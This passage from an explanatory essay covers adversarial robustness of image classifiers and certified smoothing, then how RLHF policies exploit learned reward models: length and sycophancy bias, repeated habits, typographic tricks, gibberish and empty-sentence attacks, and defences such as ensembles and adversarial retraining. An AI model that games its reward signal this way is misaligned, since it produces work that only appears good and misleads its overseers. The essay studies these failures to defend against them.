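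The theorem also assumes either unlimited data or an enormous number of examples. For finite data, the required number grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d), where d is the number of values in each image. With an ε of 8/255 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that number has more than 6,900 digits, ignoring constants. Real images may have much simpler structure than the proof allows for, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network trained on 50,000 photographs will be both robust and accurate.

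Leaderboard results suggest that at least part of the accuracy loss comes from limited data. Adding real photographs to the WideResNet-70-16's training set raised its robust accuracy by nearly nine points and its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. The two could not have risen together if they were in direct conflict at that level.

### Robust networks still don't see categories as people do

Some samples from the most robust networks look like the right object, so these networks might have learned the same categories as people. Reznik and colleagues tested this by looking for images on which robust ImageNet networks disagreed. They took the four networks in the ImageNet table above, two at a time, and gave each network in a pair a different target class, such as "lion" and "race car". They then adjusted the inputs of an image generator until each network confidently classified the same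 picture as its own target class. The generator kept the pictures more natural than changing pixels directly would have.

They made 1,008 pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture. The four networks' answers matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. The majority choice of the other people matched an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten people put in the same class.

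The test found no network among the four whose categories were clearly closer to people's. The networks' average agreement with people had to be near 50%, because the two networks in a pair always disagreed and a person could side with only one of them. One network could still have matched people on most pictures while the others did badly, but none did.

Seventeen other robust networks, which the researchers had not used to make the pictures, give a better measure of the general gap. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not reliably agree with people more often. The researchers had designed the pictures to make robust networks disagree, so agreement on ordinary photographs would probably be higher.

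A network can produce these results and still have high robust accuracy, because adversarial training controls its labels only close to the training photographs, and most of these pictures were not close to any of them. Far from the training data, the network's categories depend on how it generalises, and better protection against small changes doesn't necessarily make those categories more like human ones.

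### Certifying a prediction by vote

Adversarial training can't rule out that a better attack exists. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the prediction for a given image. The main method for large networks, randomised smoothing, makes predictions by a vote. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

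g(x) = argmax_c P[ f(x + noise) = c ],

where f is the original network.

Suppose the most common label wins a share p_A of the vote and the runner-up wins p_B. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use a theorem by Cohen and colleagues, who proved that no change with an L2 size below

(σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

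can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The attacker can gain votes fastest if the original network's boundary is flat and the change points straight at it. In the example, a change of 0.3 could then lower the winner's share from 90% to about 75%, and lowering it to 50% would take a change of 0.64.

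For a network that is wrong on 10% of noisy copies, Ford and colleagues' formula gives the same distance to the nearest error. Smoothing guarantees that the majority vote over noisy copies stays the same for any change to the image smaller than this distance. The guarantee holds because a flat boundary is the worst case, and with any other shape, a change of the same size raises the error rate by less.

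Nobody can compute the exact shares, so Hedayatnia and colleagues estimated them from 10,000 noisy copies of each image. They allowed a 0.1% chance that sampling error makes a certificate wrong. If the vote is too close, the classifier gives no answer. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 agree, the true share could be as low as about 99.93%, which gives a radius of 1.6 when σ is 0.5.

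Ordinary networks do badly on noisy images, so recent versions first remove the noise with a diffusion model. The theorem still applies, because the diffusion model and the classifier together count as the original network f. The diffusion model sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly and distorts the image. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a gradient attack to find noise that caused especially harmful distortions, and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

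Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that the label holds for any perturbation within the stated radius. The researchers tested 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, so the ImageNet figures could be off by about ten points.

| L2 radius | CIFAR-10, original smoothing method | CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues |
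|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61.0% | 69.6% | – |
| 0.5 | 43.0% | 62.8% | 74% |
| 0.75 | 32.0% | 54.6% | – |
| 1.0 | 22.0% | 46.6% | 64% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 56% |
| 3.0 | – | – | 29% |

The guarantee lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which was 75.2% for the newer CIFAR-10 classifier. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the classifier certified at a radius of 3.0 was right on 68% of unaltered images, compared with 79% for the one used at smaller radii. At small radii on CIFAR-10, an older method that adds adversarial training to smoothing did slightly better, with certified accuracy of 74.9% at 0.25 and 63.4% at 0.5.

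### What a certificate doesn't cover

These L2 guarantees are weak against attacks that change every pixel. An L∞ limit of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, well beyond the largest radius in the table for that dataset. If all the values change, a certified radius of 0.5 covers only about 2.3/255 per value. On a 224 by 224 colour image, covering 4/255 per value would require a radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in the table.

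Some methods certify robustness directly for the L∞ budget. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two numbers. An attack alone could not establish such a narrow range. But this network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The record network is 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack, though there is no proof that a stronger attack would fail.

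A certificate guarantees that the label won't change within a given radius, but not that it is correct. If the smoothed classifier labels a dog "cat", it may still certify that label over a large radius. And if a change within the radius makes a person see something else in the picture, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will keep the old label.

Each certificate also applies to one image and one kind of change. Certifying a photograph of a school bus within an L2 radius of 1.0 gives no protection if someone photographs the bus from another angle or puts a large sticker on it.

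## How training against a learned reward finds its errors

Reward models, like image classifiers, can have blind spots, and training a policy can find them without anyone intending an attack. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a learned reward function might be vulnerable to adversarial examples in the same way classifiers are.

### Turning comparisons into scores

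To train a reward model for a chatbot, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model r takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that converts its final activations into a score. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links these scores to people's choices:

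P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Training minimises the loss that Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*:

−E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ].

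Here y_w is the response people chose and y_l is the one they rejected. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. This is the same cross-entropy loss that image classifiers use, with two classes, "the first is better" and "the second is better". As with image classifiers, the loss is averaged over the training examples, so it doesn't control the score of a response unlike any of them.

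The reward model then replaces the human judges. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up. At each training step, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scores them. Training makes responses that score above the average for their prompt more likely and the others less likely. Over 200 steps, the policy writes 102,400 responses.

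### How training resembles an attack

The parts of this process correspond roughly to those of an attack on an image classifier:

| Attack on an image classifier | Training a policy |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Reward model |
| Altered image | Policy's output |
| Attacker's search | Training algorithm |
| Wrong label | Score that is too high |
| Perturbation budget | Limit on how far the policy may move |

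Training a language model normally uses only the reward model's scores, which makes it similar to a query-based black-box attack. Developers of image and video generators sometimes also pass gradients through the reward model, which is closer to a white-box attack.

An attacker usually alters one image at a time, but training changes how the policy responds to every prompt. Training therefore tends to find tricks that work on many prompts, much as a universal perturbation works on many images. The policy's outputs also don't have to be close to any particular good response, so many of the errors training finds involve visible cues rather than tiny changes.

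### Leaving the training data behind

The comparisons used to fit a reward model often involve responses from an early version of the policy. Training then makes high-scoring responses more common, including kinds that were rare or absent in the comparisons. The reward model can score these kinds too low or too high. The policy learns to avoid responses that score too low and produces more responses like those that score too high.

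Developers usually limit this drift by penalising the policy for moving away from the model it started as, π₀. Training then maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the policy's own responses. If the policy becomes ten times as likely as the original model to give some response, that response costs β × 2.3. With the β of 0.04 that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used in *A Long Way to Go*, this is only about 0.09 points of reward.

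Researchers choose a perturbation budget ε small enough that the correct label should stay the same, but using a penalty to keep the KL divergence small doesn't ensure that the quality of the responses stays the same. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a small but well-aimed change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour while increasing the KL divergence only slightly.

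### When the true reward turns down

Overoptimisation begins when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Measuring it directly would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

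They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, so the policy's weights never change. The other method was reinforcement learning, which updates the weights. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

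The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is not the strength of the KL penalty. The gold score starts at 0, rises, and then falls. Under best-of-n sampling, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times the peak distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best-of-n peak would be at d = 2, equivalent to picking the best of about 150 responses.

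Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

One of their examples uses the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado full of debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and its scores are only a substitute for human judgments.

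Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of responses outside the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy might keep raising the score for length well past the point where it helps. They didn't test this explanation separately, but random errors in the proxy would not be enough to cause the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Picking high scores then selects equally for quality and for lucky noise, so on average the true reward rises half as fast as the score and never falls.

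### What delays the downturn

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimise. Under reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while a single value of α fitted every size. According to the formula, lowering β while α stays fixed makes the peak higher and moves it further from the start.

More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially.

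Making the policy larger had less effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both performed best at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

The KL penalty made training level off sooner but did not change the gold score at any given distance from the original policy, so stopping training early would have had the same effect. The penalty also increased the proxy score at a given distance, which made it overstate quality by more. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

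They also expect the formulas to fail if a policy can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which they thought their GPT-3-era models could not do.

### How biased comparisons become exploitable cues

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Human labels can be biased, and a reward model that fits them well will learn the bias.

Training can turn a slight bias in the ratings into a large bias in the policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which raters should choose two responses equally often, but a passing influence on the raters increases one response's share to 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that response's score rises by log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, relative to the other. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional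 to e^(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the weight of the penalty. With a β of 0.04, a lead of 0.12 becomes a factor of about 20, so two responses that started out equally likely would end up at 95% and 5%. Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to flattery. If raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, the reward model will learn to reward agreement, even with false claims. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons from the same raters wouldn't remove this bias.

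The bias can depend on who provides the labels, even when all the labelers follow the same instructions. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted reward models to choices by three language models that were following a constitution written for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward model based on Gemma's choices still gave it a positive weight. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

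A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, and some of its biases come from that pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama had different values from those built on Gemma, even after training on the same comparisons. Training on more comparisons reduced the difference, but in one type of reward model it was still large after more than 630,000 comparisons.

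Response length is the best-measured cue. Singhal and colleagues trained policies on three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgements of answers to general questions; Stack, with technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with artificially generated comparisons of chatbot replies. They grouped responses by length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rest of the increase in reward came from longer responses.

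They also trained policies without a reward model, using a reward that depended only on how close a response was to a target length. They then used language models in place of human judges to compare both kinds of policy with the original model.

| Dataset | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins against original model, learned reward | Wins against original model, length-only reward |
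|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Any bias the judges have towards length can't fully explain the last column. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the original model won only 48% of comparisons, although these responses were longer than the length-only policy's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to add useful detail to reach the target.

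Longer responses were only slightly more likely to be preferred in the comparisons, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers balanced the data so that length no longer predicted the choice, the correlation disappeared and the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. Length is a shortcut much like an elephant's skin texture, because a longer response can contain more information.

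Other cues have less to do with quality. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. This is a single case, reported without figures.

Baldo and colleagues measured how such habits spread in a recent language model with 35 billion parameters. One policy learned counselling from a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, and another learned to write short stories. Both policies' reward model scores kept rising, while their scores on outside benchmarks rose and then fell. The counselling benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 by the end, and the writing benchmark score from 58.9 to 54.8.

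The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" is harmless, so a person comparing two replies might not object to it. The problem appears only across many replies, so a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect it.

### Image generators that fool their judges

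Training can also reproduce a known attack on vision models. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion to follow its prompts more closely. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and the reward measured how similar the description was to the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write text resembling that number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

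This is a typographic attack, like the "iPod" note that fooled CLIP, but nobody designed it. The training method used only the reward, without access to LLaVA's gradients. Black and colleagues don't report how often it happened. When they trained on a different reward model, a separate aesthetic score for the prompt "four wolves in the park" began to drop within 25,000 queries.

A similar failure occurred in video. *Wan-R1* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge whether generated videos showed the correct way through a maze. The generator learned to show smooth, purposeful movement along wrong paths, and the judge gave these videos high scores.

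Several reward models can share a blind spot. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues trained an image generator with four rewards: a model of human preferences called HPS, an object detector, a model that checks pictures against their prompts, and HPS combined with the detector. HPS led to garish colours, and the detector and the prompt checker led to simpler scenes. But all four led to distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

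Hong and colleagues then collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one distorted and one undistorted picture for the same prompt. HPS gave the undistorted picture a higher score in 108 pairs, which is close to chance. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. The best of the eight existing reward models they tested was right in only 133. Combining HPS with the detector couldn't prevent the distortions because neither reliably penalised them. Training still improved realism on one benchmark, where all four trained generators scored between 0.41 and 0.48, compared with 0.36 for the original.

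Video generators can also raise their scores by showing less movement. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) reports that rewards tend to favour sharp, stable pictures, which discourages motion. Su, Han and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CoRe*, using a reward model that scores a video's compressed internal representation before the generator turns it into pixels. They passed gradients from the reward model directly into the generator and added a loss to keep the generator close to real videos.

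| Training steps | Reward | Amount of motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 |

The generated videos also became more alike and moved into a region where the reward model gave high scores regardless of quality. By step 500, their average score was 0.753, compared with 0.554 for real videos. Elsewhere the paper reports different figures for step 500, with almost no loss of motion but a larger loss of image quality, so the type of damage seems to vary between runs.

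Without the extra loss, the videos began to blur at around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. Su and colleagues attribute the rapid collapse partly to the direct gradients and partly to the continuous representation, in which very small changes can raise the score. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because a language model can only replace one word or word fragment with another. This case resembles a gradient attack on an image classifier more closely than the other cases here do.

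## Deliberate attacks on reward models and attempts to harden them

Some researchers have deliberately searched for the kind of reward model errors that policy training finds by accident. These searches give a better idea of how large the errors can be. Other researchers have tried to repair reward models, often with methods borrowed from work on image classifiers.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

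In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce nonsense that a reward model scores highly. Their main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

Language models normally write fluent text, so a search that starts from one tends to stay close to ordinary language. The researchers avoided this by scrambling the model's output. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or word fragments, each with a number. One version of the attack swapped every token for another according to a fixed random shuffle. The other looked up the token numbers in a different model's vocabulary. In both versions of this black-box attack, the reward model scored only the scrambled text, and reinforcement learning used those scores to train the attacking model.

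The table gives results for two reward models on 100 prompts, with eight attack responses per prompt. The two models use different scales, so their scores can't be compared with each other.

| Text | Mean score, Llama-based model | Share beating GPT-5's answer | Mean score, Qwen-based model | Share beating GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
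| Attack, another model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack produced repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages, which scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. The attack's average lead was 26.3 points, which under the Bradley–Terry formula implies odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

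The random tokens scored badly, so the reward model doesn't simply give high scores to anything unlike its training data. Before the attacking model was trained, its scrambled text also scored badly, averaging −18.15. The reward model therefore rejects most nonsense, and its errors are in unusual sequences that a search can find but a test on random nonsense would miss. Similarly, random noise harms image classifiers far less than a computed change of the same size.

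Checking only short responses could also have missed the problem. When Zhang and colleagues cut off the responses from the other-vocabulary attack after 1,792 tokens or fewer, the average score stayed below GPT-5's. It rose from about 7 at 1,792 tokens to over 30 at the full 2,048. The search had received scores only for complete responses, which may be why the truncated ones scored so low.

### High scores for reasoning that goes nowhere

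A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, using only these step scores as the reward.

With one process reward model, Skywork-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With another, Qwen-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%, because the policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Qwen-7B penalizes wrong steps, and each solution gets the score of its worst step, so a solution that makes no mathematical claims can get a perfect score.

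Such a small policy could solve almost none of these problems to begin with, so accuracy had little room to fall. The experiment shows that the reward can rise to near its maximum without any gain in skill, but not how a policy that could already solve many of the problems would have changed.

To find out what Skywork-1.5B had rewarded, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from the following year's competition without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the gain from training came from wording.

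They also ran a white-box attack, using gradients to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The table shows its effect on eight solutions that the search had not used.

| Process reward model | Average score before | Average score with added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.287 | 0.245 |

Qwen-7B resisted this attack completely, yet during ordinary training a policy learned to earn reward from it with an empty sentence. The attack could only add tokens to a flawed solution, so the wrong steps still lowered the score, whereas the policy could leave out the mathematics altogether. As with defences for classifiers, the failure of one attack is weak evidence that others will fail.

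### Combining several reward models

Training a policy against a repaired reward model automatically acts as a mild adaptive attack, because the policy optimises whatever score the model gives. But this training is only one kind of search, and it usually stops after a fixed number of steps.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement, proportional to the variance of the five scores.

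Suppose four of the models give one response a score of 2 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 9, while all five give a second response 3. Averaging the scores picks the first response, by 3.4 to 3. Using the lowest score picks the second, by 3 to 2. Subtracting half the variance from the average also picks the second, by 3 to about −0.5.

Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a larger reward model in place of human judges, and they made a quarter of its labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, they saw no overoptimisation when they used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. Averaging still led to some overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. All three methods raised final quality, by up to about 75% with noisy labels and 30% with clean ones.

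Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the policy considerably worse.

In these tests the policy optimised the combined score directly, so its search took the defence into account. Coste and colleagues did not test a deliberate attacker, who would look for responses that all five models overrate. Such responses may well exist, because the models differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. Hong and colleagues' image rewards were much more varied, but all of them failed to prevent distorted objects.

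### Retraining on what the policy has learned to write

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the trained policy's responses and use them to retrain the reward model. This resembles adversarial training of classifiers.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi repeated the cycle four times with simulated labels, adding comparisons for 1,000 prompts each round. The most reliable approach was to train the reward model on the comparisons from every round and restart the policy from its original weights each time.

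In the first round, true quality collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero on the larger model's scale. By the fourth round, true quality stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked much worse. A policy that had already overoptimised often failed to recover even with a better reward model, partly because its responses had become too uniform for training to find better ones.

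Each round's policy searched for errors in the newly repaired reward model, so this test was adaptive to the same limited extent as the ensemble test. Wolf and colleagues did not use a deliberate attacker. Their reward models had at most 160 million parameters and their policy had 410 million, so larger systems might need more or fewer rounds.

### Searching for errors before the policy does

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a separate policy to find bad responses with high scores. They had no human judge to say which responses were bad during the search, so they used a second reward model. The attacking policy's reward was

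r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y),

where r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the second model's score and λ is usually greater than 1. This applied only if the target scored the response above its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise the attacking policy received a much lower reward. The search therefore favoured responses that the target overrated and the second model considered terrible.

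An attack succeeded if the target preferred a response that the judges considered worse. The table compares the attack with TextFooler, an older method that replaces words with synonyms. People judged 50 examples for each method.

| Target | TextFooler, judged by people | New attack, judged by people | New attack, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | New attack, judged by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
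| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model favored long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model favored text without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly to or from the Skywork model and not at all between the other two, whereas many attacks on image classifiers do transfer between models.

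To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary response marked as better than an adversarial one. They then retrained the model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too alike. The full process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

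This was a stronger test than the previous two repairs faced, because the researchers trained a new attacking policy against each repaired model. But they always used the same method, which searches mainly through readable text and can't find an error that both reward models share. The scrambling attack produces gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues suggest training on as a future defence.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used the reward model to guide the search for responses it misjudged. They started with a policy trained to write good responses. At each word, they chose a continuation that lowered the score from among the policy's most likely ones, which produced good responses that the reward model underrated. They then did the reverse with a policy trained to write bad responses. They generated variants for only 5% of the training pairs and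 added those that fooled the reward model to the training data with correct labels.

After retraining, accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had only 512 test pairs, so these differences could be due to chance. The retrained models were more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to capital letters. The tests used fixed types of change that weren't chosen to exploit the retrained models' weaknesses, so they don't show how the models would withstand an attacker who knew the defence. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the models would be robust to every change.

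### Training the attacker and the reward model together

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) alternated between training a generator and a process reward model. The generator took a correct step from a mathematical solution and tried to introduce an error. It scored 1 if the reward model accepted the wrong step, 0 if the reward model rejected it, and −1 if the step was still correct. An automatic checker compared each altered step with the original.

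The generator's errors became more subtle over time. On a problem about dice, the generator first miscounted the odd faces, then misread the rules, and finally averaged two probabilities without weighting them. Half of the reward model's training examples were correct steps. The rest came from both current and earlier generators, so that the reward model would still detect older kinds of errors.

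The researchers then used the reward model to guide other language models through mathematics problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best competing process reward model, although the simple average of their listed results is about 2.3. Training Gemma-3-12B on the reward model's scores raised its accuracy on a set of 500 problems from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 83.0% when it was trained with the competing reward model and 80.0% when it was rewarded only for correct final answers.

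A policy trained on this reward model therefore learned to solve more problems, unlike the policy in *Reward Under Attack*. But Gemma-3-12B is much larger and could already solve most of the problems. Although the reward model faced an adaptive opponent throughout training, these results measure how useful it is, not how well the finished version would resist a new attacker. It still had blind spots. For example, it accepted solutions that applied a theorem without meeting its conditions, perhaps because the generator rarely produced such errors.

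Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, combined several kinds of attack during training. One made simple spelling and word-order changes, one used gradients to swap tokens, and one inserted unrelated sentences. For each altered text y′, training added a penalty proportional to

max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²,

so the altered text costs nothing unless it scores higher than the original. If the original scores 2, a corrupted copy that scores 1 adds no penalty, while one that scores 4 adds a penalty of 4 times the chosen weight. The researchers also used PGD on the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. These numbers can change gradually, as pixel values can.

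They report that training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. Combining the training methods worked better, even against an attack that one of them specifically targeted. It also reduced overoptimisation when they trained a policy.

Tamber and colleagues tested reward models by editing a rejected response until it outscored the preferred one. They tried 256 candidate edits per step for up to 512 steps, because shorter searches could make a model look more robust than it was. One attack used the reward model's gradients, and another used a type of word replacement that the combined training had not included. This test was broader than those used on the other repairs, but the attacks were still standard ones that had not been designed to exploit what the combined training missed.

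### How far the comparison with image classifiers goes

Image classifiers and reward models both learn from a finite set of human judgements, and a search can find inputs that each gets badly wrong. Researchers have measured this in both settings, including how random inputs differ from optimised ones. For both, training on the errors that a search finds helps, but some errors remain. The differences between the two kinds of model affect how much the results on classifiers can tell us about reward models.

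Text is discrete, so even the smallest change replaces a whole token, which a reader may notice. Bukharin and colleagues cite this as a reason attacks on language models are harder to carry out and robustness is harder to define. TextFooler's low success rates fit that view. But discreteness doesn't prevent attacks that write a whole response from scratch, and those were far more successful.

Researchers also have no agreed perturbation budget for text within which they could assume that quality stays the same. Changing one word in a response can reverse its meaning, and two responses with no words in common can be equally good. Someone therefore has to judge the quality of each response, unless it is obvious gibberish. Without an agreed budget, researchers have no defined set of changes for a certificate like those from randomised smoothing to cover, and two hardened reward models are difficult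 to compare.

The KL penalty limits the search, but it blocks some errors much better than others. If the original model gives each of the 2,048 tokens in a piece of gibberish a probability of 1 in 1,000, writing that gibberish every time would mean a KL divergence of about 14,000. With a β of 0.04, the penalty would be about 566 points, far more than the 26 points gained over GPT-5's answers. Repeated tokens are easier to predict, so the real penalty could be lower. Zhang and colleagues had turned the penalty off, and a policy in normal training would be very unlikely to reach their gibberish.

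The penalty offers little protection, however, against errors that look like ordinary text, such as the empty sentence that fooled Qwen-7B. If the original model would respond with only that sentence once in 1,000 attempts, the penalty for writing it every time would be just 0.28 points at the same β, while its reward is 1.0.

Developers also control the search, which the owner of a deployed classifier may not. They can inspect the policy's responses, ask people for new labels, stop training early or start again. The policy also needn't search as hard as an attacker, because its true quality can improve for a long time before the reward model's errors outweigh the gains, whereas one success may be enough for an attacker. These advantages depend on people noticing the errors, which is harder when a response is long or technical.

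### Does good behaviour need a perfect grader?

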